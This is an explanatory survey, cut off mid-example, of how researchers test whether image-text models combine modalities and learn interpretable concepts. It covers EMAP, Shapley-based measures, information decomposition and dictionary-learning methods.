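# Do multimodal models learn interpretable concepts by combining image and text, and how can the claim be tested?

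## The claim and the terms it uses

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes in more than one kind of input, or modality. The models discussed here take in images and text, and they find photographs that match a description, write captions and answer questions about pictures. Internally, they represent images and text as long lists of numbers. Researchers search these numbers for patterns that a person would recognise, which they call concepts. A concept is a direction, a group of directions or a cluster in the numbers that researchers interpret as standing for something like "spider" or "sarcasm".

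The disputed claim is that models learn interpretable concepts by combining image and text. Some critics reply that many models barely combine the two. Others suspect that the concepts come from the method used to find them, not from the model. Both disputes are hard to settle without knowing where a model can combine image and text, which depends on its design.

### From pixels and words to vectors

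A neural network computes only with numbers, so it must first convert sentences and photographs into vectors (ordered lists of numbers). *ViLT* (Kim, Son and Kim, 2021) describes one of the simplest ways to do this. The model splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("giraffe" becomes three tokens), and looks up each token in a table that holds 768 numbers for it. It cuts the image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and multiplies the pixel values of each square by a matrix, which also gives 768 numbers. A picture of 384 by 640 pixels yields 240 such squares. The model then adds numbers to each vector to mark its position and whether it came from the text or the image. Training adjusts the values in the table and the matrix over millions of examples to improve the model's performance on its task.

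The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Most of these models use a type of network called a transformer, in which each layer updates every vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors in the sequence. The vector for "lovely" starts from the same table entry in every sentence, but by the last layer it also reflects the words around it. A feature is a quantity that researchers can measure at some layer, either one of the 768 numbers in a vector (a neuron) or a weighted sum of them (a direction). A feature "fires" on an input when its value for that input is high.

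### Where image and text meet

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, the best-known dual encoder. One network turns an image into a vector, and a separate network turns a text into a vector of the same length. CLIP outputs the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. The team gathered 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet to train it. Each training step compared every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, then adjusted the weights to raise the similarity of true pairs and lower that of all other pairings. *How Much Can CLIP Benefit Vision-and-Language Tasks?* (2021) calls this a "shallow-interaction design" because image and text are combined only in the final similarity calculation.

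In a fused model, image and text features influence each other inside the network. ViLT does this from the start (early fusion). It joins the text and image vectors into one sequence, and all twelve layers mix them. *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) proposed ALBEF, which fuses late. Its image encoder has twelve layers and its text encoder six. A training objective like CLIP's aligns their outputs, and six further layers then combine the text and image vectors. Li and colleagues justify those extra layers by arguing that separate encoders match images with captions remarkably well but cannot model the more complex interactions that other tasks need.

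Many recent systems instead start with a trained language model and feed images into it. Liu, Li and colleagues built LLaVA (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023) by connecting CLIP's image encoder to the language model Vicuna with one learned matrix. The matrix converts image features into vectors of the same length as word vectors, and Vicuna processes these image tokens in one sequence with the words. Google's Gemma 3 works similarly. It cuts an 896-by-896-pixel image into 4,096 patches and averages neighbouring ones to leave 256 image tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Image and text influence each other inside such models, so strictly speaking they are fused models too. LLaVA differs from ViLT and ALBEF mainly because Vicuna had learned its features from text before it received any images.

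### One photograph, three claims

*Multi-Modal Sarcasm Detection in Twitter with Hierarchical Fusion Model* (Cai, Cai and Wan, 2019) uses the example of a real tweet that says "What a wonderful weather!" above a picture of dark clouds. A reader needs both the text and the picture to recognize the sarcasm, because the text could be sincere on its own and the picture only shows clouds. At least three different things could be true of a model that handles this tweet well.

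The most basic is that its output depends on image and text jointly. Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *MULTIVIZ*, take over a definition from statistics: there is an interaction when no pair of separate functions, one of the image and one of the text, adds up to the model's output. A model without any interaction is additive. Take a model that gives each post a sarcasm score between 0 and 1, and try two photos with two captions (the scores are invented):

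| | "lovely weather" | "awful weather" |
|---|---|---|
| photo of a storm | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| photo of a sunny beach | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In an additive model, the two diagonals of this table must have the same sum, because each sum includes both photo scores and both caption scores once. Here one diagonal gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 and the other gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. An additive model can't produce these numbers, so the model must be using the combination of image and text.

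The claim that a model has a shared concept means that some feature inside the model responds to the same content whether it arrives as an image or as text. A storm feature, for example, would fire on a photo of a storm and also on the sentence "a storm is coming" with no photo attached. OpenAI, which built CLIP, reported in 2021 that one CLIP neuron fires on pictures of a spider, the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Because the word was shown as a picture, it went through the image encoder. The finding is therefore evidence that CLIP's image encoder links written words to the things they name, but it leaves open whether the text encoder has a matching feature.

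The most ambitious claim is that a feature represents a joint concept, one present only in the combination of image and text. An irony feature, for example, would activate strongly for the storm image captioned "lovely weather" but stay low for the image alone, the caption alone, and the same image captioned "awful weather". In *Beyond the Literal*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar example, a cheerful cartoon dog captioned "another great Monday". They define the intended meaning as the part of the model's combined representation that neither the image nor the text can explain by itself. They argue that current models tend to miss this meaning and instead describe the dog or summarise the caption. A model can evidently mix image and text in every layer and still produce a literal reading.

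### Why evidence for one claim does not carry over

Information theory can distinguish these claims. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) splits the information that two inputs give about an answer into redundancy (both inputs carry it), uniqueness (only one does) and synergy (it emerges only when both are present). Its clearest example is XOR, where the answer is yes if exactly one of two switches is on. When the switches are set at random, neither switch alone gives any information about the answer, but the two together determine it, so there is 1 bit of synergy and no redundancy. If the answer is instead yes only when both switches are on, there are 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. These quantities describe a task or a model's predictions, not its internal features, but in features too, content that both inputs share and content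 that only their combination holds can occur together or separately.

A model can also have a concept shared by image and text without any interaction between the two. For example, a storm alarm could measure how stormy the photo looks and how stormy the caption sounds, then add the two scores. Conversely, a model's output can depend on the combination of image and text while that dependence is spread over hundreds of features, none of which a person could name. A model could also have an irony feature in a middle layer that has no effect on its output.

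*Better Together* (2025) used 690 television clips labeled for sarcasm to examine a network trained on unpaired images and text. In several neurons, the response to the video correlated with the response to the words more strongly than in any neuron of an untrained network. This is decent evidence for shared features. But the correlation compares separate responses to each modality, so it cannot detect meaning that arises only when the two are combined, as it often does in sarcasm.

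Accuracy is also an unreliable guide to whether a model combines image and text. On the Twitter data of Cai and colleagues, always answering "not sarcastic" was right 60.2% of the time. A classifier given only the image scored 64.8%, one given only the text scored 81.9%, and their fused model scored 83.4%. Joining the text vector to the image vector gave 81.0%, slightly worse than text alone. Most of the sarcasm in these tweets was apparently detectable from the wording, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can interpret a storm photo against its caption.

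The difference between the claims is clearest in CLIP. The image encoder never receives the caption, so each of its features has the same value for the storm photo whether the caption is "lovely weather", "awful weather" or missing. Likewise, the text encoder never receives the photo. The design alone therefore shows, without an experiment, that no feature in either encoder can be a joint concept. Shared concepts are possible but not guaranteed. Training pushes a storm photo and the words "a storm at sea" towards similar vectors, and storm features in both encoders would be a natural way to achieve this. However, *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) notes that the concepts researchers extract from such models tend to fire for images only or for text only.

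CLIP's image and text do not interact during encoding, but they do in its last step, a dot product that multiplies image numbers by text numbers. A sum of two separate scores cannot in general reproduce a product. If CLIP scores the storm with "awful weather" and the beach with "lovely weather" above the two crossed pairings, as one would expect, its output fails the additive test. For each post, however, CLIP gives only one number for how well the caption fits the image, and a poor fit could mean irony or an unrelated caption. Kim and colleagues trained a small classifier on the product of CLIP's image and text vectors for NLVR2, a test of whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. It reached 50.99%, where guessing gives 50%. They tried one way of combining the vectors on one test, so the result does not set a limit on what the vectors contain.

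### What "interpretable" can mean

In the least demanding sense, a feature is interpretable if people agree on a name for it. In the MULTIVIZ study, Liang and colleagues asked 15 people to name features of LXMERT, a fused model that answers questions about pictures. Agreement was 0.18 (1 would be perfect) among people who saw only which parts of a single example activated the feature. It was 0.69 among those who also saw other examples that activated it strongly, with the relevant parts highlighted. There were no correct names to check against, so the study used agreement as a proxy for accuracy.

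It is harder to predict when a feature will fire. A person told that a feature means "storm" would have to say which new photos and captions will activate it. Suppose the feature really tracks large grey areas. Its strongest examples may all be storm photographs, so everyone may agree on "storm" but fail to predict that a picture of wet concrete will also activate it.

The word can also have a causal sense, in which changing the feature changes the output in the way the feature's name suggests. OpenAI found a CLIP neuron that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Forcing it to fire made the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added the direction for an object to a model's internal activations while it captioned real photographs that did not contain the object. The object then appeared in up to 87%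 of the captions. Results like these show that a direction can steer the output, but not that the model relies on that direction when nobody intervenes.

A useful feature does not necessarily fit any of these senses. Yun, Bhalla and colleagues (2022), in *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?*, tested CLIP, ViLT and ALBEF. They found that the models' scores for simple attributes, such as the colour of a bird's wing, helped a classifier recognise the species. But the classifier did not combine those scores as a person who knew the bird's attributes would.

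### How a feature gets its name

Most discovery claims rest on a similar procedure. Researchers run a trained model on a large set of images and texts and record its activations at some layer. They may then sort the activations into clusters, or use a small extra network called a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. For each candidate feature, they collect the inputs that activate it most strongly, and often add a saliency map, which highlights the pixels and words that are supposed to affect it. Finally, a person, or increasingly another model, reviews this material and proposes a name for the feature.

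The name people give a feature can depend as much on what is highlighted in the examples as on the examples themselves. One feature in the MULTIVIZ study activated on pictures of people holding sports equipment. The equipment was highlighted, so people named the feature after it. Liang and colleagues remark that if the ground had been highlighted instead, "outdoor ground" would have been the right conclusion from the same pictures.

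*Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses a separate model to propose up to two names for each sparse-autoencoder feature, one from the images that activate it and one from the texts. It labels a feature "multimodal" based on how close the two names are in meaning, as measured by CLIP and a similar model, ALIGN. This tests for concepts that images and texts share, so a feature for the irony of the storm post would probably fail, since the photos would suggest a name like "dark clouds" and the captions a name like "praise".

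## Measuring whether a model combines image and text

A feature can hardly represent irony if the model's output never depends on image and text together. Researchers can test for that dependence from the outputs alone, before they search the model for features. A complex model that mixes image and text may be more accurate than a simple one only because it processes the text better. The common shortcut of comparing their accuracies therefore doesn't show that the mixing helped.

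### Additive and interactive functions

An additive model's score for a text *t* and an image *v* is *f*(*t*, *v*) = *g*(*t*) + *h*(*v*), where *g* depends only on the text and *h* only on the image. Any other model is interactive. A model that chooses among several answers has one score per answer, and the definition applies to each score.

The definition allows *g* and *h* to be arbitrarily complicated. Two large neural networks, one for captions and one for photos, still make an additive model if the last step just adds their scores. In an additive model, the photo cannot change the effect of the caption, so replacing one caption with another shifts the score by the same amount for every photo. An additive model that scored how well captions fit photos would therefore rank the captions in the same order for every photo, which would make it useless for matching.

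### How EMAP works

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, proposed a test called EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive projection). It replaces a trained model's scores with those of the closest additive model and checks how much accuracy this costs. For *N* examples, each a text with its image, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on all *N* × *N* pairings of a text with an image, including those that never occurred in the data. Put the scores in a table with one row per text and one column per image.
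2. Average each row, which gives every text its mean score over all images. Average each column, which gives every image its mean score over all texts.
3. For each original pair, add the text's average to the image's average and subtract the grand mean of the whole table.

The subtraction is necessary because both averages already include the overall level of the scores. (One formula in the paper prints a plus sign here, but the pseudocode and the worked example both subtract.) A small table with invented scores shows the arithmetic:

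| | photo A | photo B | average |
|---|---|---|---|
| caption 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| caption 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| average | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

For caption 1 with photo A, EMAP gives 2 + 2.5 − 1.5 = 3, the original score. Adding the 1.5 instead of subtracting it would give 6. The other three scores also stay the same, at 1, 2 and 0, because the table was already additive. Caption 1 scores one point more than caption 2 with either photo, and photo A scores two points more than photo B with either caption.

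Now suppose the scores are 1 and −1 in the first row and −1 and 1 in the second. Every row, every column and the whole table average 0, so EMAP returns four zeros. This happens because the scores consist entirely of interaction, which EMAP removes.

Most tables lie in between. The sarcasm scores from the previous section were 0.9 for the storm captioned "lovely weather" and 0.1 for the other three combinations. EMAP changes them to 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 and −0.1. Every score changes, but if the model calls a post sarcastic when its score is above 0.5, every decision stays the same. Unchanged accuracy under EMAP therefore means that interactions did not affect which answers were right, though the scores may still contain interactions.

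This loophole matters less for more complex rules. With one yes-or-no fact about the text and one about the image, there are 16 possible rules for a yes-or-no answer. Hessel and Lee point out that additive models can fit 14 of them, all except XOR ("exactly one of the two") and its opposite. But when they sampled more than five million random logical rules over three facts about the text and three about the image, additive models could not fit any of them perfectly.

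Hessel and Lee also prove that EMAP's output is the unique additive approximation with the smallest squared error over all *N* × *N* pairings. CLIP's score is the dot product of a text vector and an image vector. The part that EMAP removes is their dot product after subtracting the average text vector from the text vector and the average image vector from the image vector. This part measures how well what is distinctive about the caption matches what is distinctive about the photo.

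### The results of 2020

Hessel and Lee began with artificial data that no additive model could classify accurately. They drew pairs of random vectors, one serving as the "text" and the other as the "image", and labelled each pair by the sign of its dot product. A small neural network got 99.0% of the test pairs right. Its EMAP got 53.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

They then tested LXMERT, the fused model from the MULTIVIZ study, on VQA2 and GQA, two question-answering datasets balanced so that the question alone would not give the answer away. EMAP cut LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA2 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA, so LXMERT was clearly using interactions on both datasets. The additive remainder did about as well as older models that received only the question, and much better than always giving the most common answer (23.4% and 18.1%).

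The surprise came from seven tasks based on posts from Instagram, Twitter and Reddit, which nobody had balanced in this way. For each task Hessel and Lee trained a linear model, which is additive, and several interactive models. They then applied EMAP to the best interactive one:

| Task | Metric | Linear model | Best interactive model | Its EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: intent of the post | AUC | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
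| Instagram: semiotic relation of image and caption | AUC | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| Instagram: literal overlap of image and caption | AUC | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Twitter: whether the image shows or adds to the text | F1 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Reddit: which of two posts was more popular | accuracy | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Twitter: sentiment, 600 tweets | AUC | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Twitter: sentiment, 4,000 tweets | accuracy | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

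(AUC and F1 are alternatives to accuracy that cope better with classes of unequal size. Higher is better for both.)

Only the task about what the image shows or adds had a noticeable loss, 2.4 F1 points. Even on that task, the model and its EMAP gave the same label to 85.5% of the tweets, while only 75.5% of the labels stayed the same when the model was retrained from a different random starting point. On the other six tasks, the model and its EMAP gave the same label to more than 95% of the examples.

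The larger sentiment dataset is the best example of why comparing accuracies is misleading. The interactive model beat the linear one by almost five points, but an additive version of the interactive model kept nearly all of that gain. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from better processing within each modality, without combining text and image.

Hessel and Lee offer three possible explanations. The tasks may not need complex reasoning across image and text, although this would not explain any remaining gap between machines and people. Interactions may take far more training data to learn than these datasets contain, most of which had only a few thousand examples or fewer. Or the models may have processed each modality too poorly for combining them to help much. If either of the last two explanations is right, stronger models trained on more data should show more interaction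 on the same tasks.

### What the other measures count

Two later measures use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Each player receives the average of what they add to every possible group of the other players. In these measures, the players are parts of the input, the winnings are the model's output, and masking a part removes it from the group.

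Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, compute a Shapley value for every word and image patch, which estimates how much it contributes to the model's output. They add up the sizes of the words' values, ignoring the signs, and divide by the total for words and patches. This gives the text's share of the output, and the rest is the image's share. They wanted a measure that does not depend on accuracy, because checking whether accuracy drops when an input is deleted can be a poor test. Suppose a model correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a photo of a dog. It will probably also reject the caption when the photo is missing, so accuracy stays the same and the photo appears not to matter.

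MM-SHAP measures how much each modality contributes, which is not the same as how much they interact. InterSHAP, from Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, does measure interaction. It takes the output for the full input, subtracts the output for text alone and the output for the image alone, and adds back the output when both are masked. InterSHAP is the share of the model's total behaviour that this interaction term accounts for. Two invented models with one word and one image patch show the difference:

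| | Nothing | Text only | Image only | Both | MM-SHAP, text share | InterSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 0% |
| Purely interactive model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 50% | 100% |

MM-SHAP measures only how much a model relies on each modality, so a balanced score is not evidence that the model combines them. When Parcalabescu and Frank tested models on telling correct captions from subtly wrong ones, the text share averaged 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT and between 56% and 62% for four versions of ALBEF.

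Wenderoth and colleagues also tested InterSHAP on artificial data. It attributed 98.0% of behaviour to interaction in a network trained on an XOR task, and 0.2% in one whose task needed only one of the two inputs. Another network, trained on data with no meaningful information, did no better than guessing. EMAP changed its score by only 0.6 points, but InterSHAP attributed 57.8% of its behaviour to interaction, apparently because the network had learned to use combinations of inputs that were irrelevant to the right answers. Both figures are correct because InterSHAP measures interaction even when it doesn't improve accuracy, and EMAP's comparison only tests for that improvement.

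EMAP needs labels only for the accuracy comparison, though Wenderoth and colleagues list the need for labels as a weakness of the method. The projection uses only the model's scores, so counting how often a model and its EMAP disagree requires no labels. A more serious drawback is the amount of computation. EMAP requires 250,000 runs of the model for 500 examples, while InterSHAP with two modalities needs only the four conditions in the table for each example.

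Partial information decomposition, which the previous section introduced with the XOR example, instead measures synergy, the information about the answer that only the combination of image and text provides. To calculate it, we consider every imaginary dataset in which the image and the text each relate to the answer exactly as they do in the real data, but the relation between image and text can vary. Synergy is the information that image and text together give about the answer in the real data, minus the least they give in any of these datasets.

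Calculating synergy requires a fixed list of possible answers and, for real images and sentences, a trained network to approximate the result. The result can disagree with EMAP. For example, the rule "yes only if both switches are on" has 0.5 bits of synergy, but adding a score for each switch and applying a cutoff to the total reproduces the rule without error.

### Do current models still look additive?

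Nobody appears to have published an EMAP analysis of a 2025 or 2026 vision-language model on the seven social-media tasks, so strictly speaking, whether the 2020 finding still holds is an open question. Plenty of indirect evidence suggests that the answer depends heavily on the task.

In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) applied the decomposition to the predictions of 26 open models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. Synergy was high on MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning, and on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not in the picture. On Reefknot (relations between objects) and PMC-VQA (medical images), information from the language side alone dominated. Consistent with this, models with more synergy lost more accuracy when the image was removed, with a rank correlation of 0.81 on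 MMBench and 0.74 on POPE, but only 0.46 on Reefknot and 0.40 on PMC-VQA.

Synergy also varied widely between models on the same test. On MMBench, it was 1.11 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.17 for Gemma3-4B. When Xiu and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5, its synergy stayed negligible while only the connection between the image encoder and the language model was being trained, then rose once the language model itself was trained on visual instructions. This fits the idea that models can learn interactions if the training requires them.

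A model may achieve high synergy fairly easily, though. A model that receives a photo without the question cannot know which option is correct, and in one example from Xiu and colleagues, four models tested this way spread their guesses evenly over the options. Almost anything the image contributes will then count as synergy, even if the model only matches the word "car" to the car in the photo.

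*How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) seems to contradict these results. Wu and colleagues analysed LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 on six kinds of GQA question and concluded that the models hardly fuse image and text. At the final layer of LLaVA-1.5, language-only information made up about 82% of the total. Synergy was between 2.5% and 11% in the paper's detailed results, depending on the type of question, although the abstract gives a figure below 2%.

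The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. Xiu and colleagues decompose the information in the model's inputs, while Wu and colleagues decompose the information in its internal vectors, layer by layer. By the final layer, the vectors at the positions of the question's words contain a good deal of information from the image, and the method counts all of it as language. Wu and colleagues describe this process as translating vision into language. Their absolute numbers also need caution, because the totals run from 14 to 32 bits, while 11 bits are enough to distinguish GQA's roughly 1,800 candidate answers. They present the method as a stable proxy rather than an exact decomposition, and these totals confirm that it is not exact.

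MM-SHAP scores also show a heavy reliance on text. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) applied MM-SHAP to four models built on language models. Text contributed between 85% and 97% on VQA, compared with 51.5% for LXMERT in their earlier study. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and the score cannot show whether the image's small contribution came from interaction with the text.

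For newer models, most of the evidence comes from removing the image. A drop in accuracy shows that the image matters, but not necessarily that it interacts with the text, because an additive model's accuracy would also drop. No drop is more informative, because it suggests that the model's accuracy did not depend on combining image and text.

Models can answer many questions in some popular benchmarks without seeing the images. *MMGist* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, without the images. It reports an accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on the expert-level benchmark MMMU. By contrast, *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used questions designed to require the image, and six open models lost between 34 and 61 points without it. The effect of removing images can also vary within one benchmark. In *Where Do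 Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.6V scored almost the same with and without images on some tasks, but lost up to 60 points without them on others.

The tasks most like those of 2020 show smaller and less consistent effects:

- In *Exploring Vision Language Models for Multimodal and Multilingual Stance Detection* (2025), adding the image to a tweet generally helped models identify the author's stance, but it made InternVL2 worse.
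- In *ORBIT* (2026), a study of fact-checking across languages, images raised accuracy by 5.5 points for Qwen3-VL, 2.8 for LFM2-VL and 0.7 for Gemma 4.
- *PragMatch* (2026) tests whether models can tell deliberate incongruity between image and text from a plain mismatch. Three of the four models in its image-removal test did better without the image. LLaVA-1.6-7B, for instance, went from 50.6% to 71.6%.

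The *PragMatch* result matters most for claims about joint concepts such as irony, because the task tests meaning that comes from an image and its caption together. The models tested are relatively small and no longer recent, so stronger ones may well do better.

Current models can evidently use interactions between image and text when a task requires them, as LXMERT already could in 2020. It would not be surprising if they were still nearly additive on some of the seven social-media tasks. In that case, a lack of training data or weak processing of each modality would be a less plausible explanation, and the tasks themselves would be the more likely cause.

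### Logits, probabilities and unnatural inputs

Whether a model counts as additive can depend on the scale used to measure its output. Most classifiers compute a logit, which can be any number, and then convert it to a probability between 0 and 1. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, so adding to a logit means multiplying the odds.

A model that only adds separate evidence from image and text can appear to combine them when its outputs are read as probabilities. For example, a sarcasm detector might start from odds of 1 to 729, with a storm photo and the caption "lovely weather" each multiplying the odds by 81. The probability of sarcasm is then about 0.001 with neither, 0.1 with only one, and 0.9 with both (odds of 9 to 1). These probabilities resemble those of a model that recognises sarcasm only in the combination, because 0.9 and 0.001 add up to far more than 0.1 and 0.1. On the logit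 scale, however, the photo and caption each add a fixed amount, so EMAP would find no interaction.

The methods use different scales, and neither scale is the correct one. EMAP uses logits, and InterSHAP uses probabilities. MM-SHAP used CLIP's raw matching score but the probabilities of ALBEF and LXMERT. *MultiSHAP* (2025) computes an interaction for every pair of a word and an image patch. It uses logits for question answering and cosine similarity for image–text retrieval. Percentages from different methods are therefore hard to compare.

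Some interactions don't have this problem. If changing the caption raises the score for one photo and lowers it for another, as in the table of 1s and −1s, no rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can make the model additive. Reports of interaction would be more convincing if they included how often such reversals occur.

All of these methods also run the model on inputs it would rarely or never receive in practice. With 500 examples, 99.8% of the pairings in EMAP combine a text with another example's image, such as the question "What colour is the bus?" with a photo of a kitchen. The model's score for that pairing may be arbitrary, but it counts as much as any other. Masking has the same drawback, whether it blacks out parts of the image, as in MM-SHAP, or replaces a whole modality with random noise, as in Xiu and colleagues' method.

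Measuring whether a model combines image and text requires some artificial pairings. If researchers use only natural pairs and each text occurs with just one image, a function of the text alone could reproduce all of the model's scores, and no method could distinguish an interactive model from an additive one. Researchers could choose plausible artificial pairings, for example by exchanging captions only among photos of similar scenes, but the result would then depend on that choice.

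InterSHAP estimates are noisier on small datasets. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that a new training objective raised InterSHAP from 5.8% to 7.3% on UR-FUNNY, a humour dataset, though each figure varied by about two points. On MUStARD, a sarcasm dataset with 138 examples, the estimates were too noisy to compare.

A result also applies only to one trained model on one dataset. Hessel and Lee state that EMAP cannot establish what kind of reasoning a task fundamentally requires. The same LXMERT architecture depended strongly on interactions for VQA2 but hardly at all for predicting which Reddit post would be more popular, so a claim that a model "combines image and text" is incomplete unless the dataset is specified.

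Image and text can also interact in a model without involving recognisable features. In an extreme case, Hessel and Lee trained a network on random vectors, which had no content that a person could name. To find out whether a model has a concept of irony, researchers have to examine its internal features and, eventually, intervene on them.

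## Finding candidate concepts by clustering and dictionary learning

To look for concepts inside a model, researchers first record its features on many inputs. Recording *p* numbers for each of *n* inputs gives a matrix with *n* rows and *p* columns. An image encoder may produce 768 numbers for every patch of every photo, far too many for a person to read. Concept-discovery methods compress this matrix into a short, readable list of patterns. They return such a list for any data, which makes it hard to tell whether the patterns reflect the model or the method.

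### One problem with different restrictions

In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) point out that the common methods all solve versions of the same problem. Each approximates the feature matrix *A* by a product, *A* ≈ *UV*ᵀ. The dictionary *V* holds *k* patterns, each with *p* numbers. The codes *U* give the amount of each pattern needed to rebuild each input's features. Each method fits *U* and *V* by minimizing the squared difference between *A* and *UV*ᵀ.

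The methods differ in the restrictions they put on codes and dictionary, and these restrictions decide in advance what a concept can be:

| Method | Restriction | A concept is |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | each input has one code of 1, and the rest are 0 | a centre |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | no negative codes or dictionary entries | a direction |
| Subspace clustering, then PCA | each group of inputs has its own small set of directions | a subspace |
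| Sparse autoencoder | large dictionary, but few non-zero codes per input | a direction |

K-means looks for *k* centres that minimise the sum of squared distances between each vector and its nearest centre. It starts from *k* provisional centres, often chosen at random, and assigns every vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the mean of its vectors and repeats both steps until no vector changes cluster. Neither step can increase the sum, so the procedure always stops, but it may stop at a poor solution. Different starting points can also lead to different clusters.

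Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) rebuilds each vector by adding patterns, never subtracting them. It can therefore assign several concepts to one input, whereas k-means assigns only one.

This difference matters for joint concepts. Suppose a fused model has one feature that measures how stormy the photo is and another that measures how much the caption praises the weather. Four kinds of post have the values (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), and the last kind is ironic because the caption praises the weather in a photo of a storm. NMF with two patterns finds "storm" and "praise" and rebuilds all four kinds exactly. K-means with four clusters also fits them exactly, but it puts the ironic posts in their own cluster. A researcher could easily name that cluster "irony", although neither feature depends on both image and text. A cluster of ironic posts is therefore weak evidence that the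 model has a joint concept.

NMF requires non-negative features, but many transformer layers produce negative values. Researchers therefore often use semi-NMF, which requires only the codes to be non-negative. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) found that semi-NMF gave more varied concepts than k-means, whose concepts shared many of the same words.

A method that fits the data more closely can find less stable concepts. Fel and colleagues compared k-means and NMF with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions, at right angles to each other, along which the vectors vary most. On the last layer of ResNet50, an image classifier, PCA had the lowest reconstruction error (0.54, against 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means). But its concepts changed most between subsets of the images (0.38, against 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means).

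### Subspaces and sparse autoencoders

A single direction may be too narrow for a concept such as "car", which covers sports cars and ambulances. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, therefore define a concept as a subspace, meaning all weighted sums of a small set of directions, and find these subspaces in two stages.

The first stage is an algorithm from *Sparse Subspace Clustering* (2012). It rewrites each vector as a combination of as few other vectors as possible. Those other vectors tend to come from the same subspace, so the algorithm treats the weights as links in a network, and a second algorithm divides the network into groups. Two vectors can end up in the same group even if they are far apart. In the second stage, PCA finds the main directions within each group, and these form the dictionary entries for that concept.

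The subspaces need not be at right angles to one another. A vector can be divided among them in only one way as long as their directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. When Vielhaben and colleagues required right angles, the method consistently detected only one relevant concept per class, usually the whole object.

A sparse autoencoder turns a feature vector *h* into codes *z* = σ(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ), where σ sets many codes to zero and makes the others positive. It then rebuilds the vector as *ĥ* = *W*_d*z* + *b*_d. The columns of *W*_d are the learned directions, and there are usually many more of them than entries in *h*. Training minimises the squared error between *h* and *ĥ*. To keep the codes sparse, some versions add a penalty on their size, while the TopK version keeps only a fixed number of the largest codes.

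*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that these versions suit different kinds of concepts. Those with a simple threshold work best when a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest. TopK suits concepts that differ in angle and all need the same number of directions. Each version tends to miss concepts that break its assumptions, so a concept's absence from a dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

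### What a good fit cannot prove

Researchers often report how much of the variance a set of clusters explains, but this figure can easily be high even when the data contains no groups.

Numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12. The best centres for k-means with *k* = 4 are 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, and each cluster is an interval of length 1/4. The variance within each interval is (1/4)²/12 = 1/192, which is 1/16 of the original, so k-means explains 15/16 (93.75%) of the variance. Yet the numbers have no natural groups, and 0.249 and 0.251 are in different clusters only because k-means had to divide the range into four.

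With *k* clusters, 1/*k*² of the variance of such numbers is left unexplained, so ten clusters would explain 99%. (*Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (Schubert, 2022) gives 1/*k* because it adds up the variances of the intervals when it should average them.) In *d* dimensions the unexplained share is roughly *k* to the power −2/*d*, so four clusters of evenly spread vectors with 768 numbers would leave more than 99% unexplained. An explained variance of 50% would be unimpressive for a single number but remarkable for 768, so the figure means little without a baseline for the same number of dimensions.

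Real groups may also be the wrong ones. CLIP and similar models place image vectors and text vectors in separate regions, a separation known as the modality gap. Suppose there are two topics, storms and dogs, and each vector has just two numbers:

| | storm | dog |
|---|---|---|
| photo | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| text | (4, 0) | (4, 1) |

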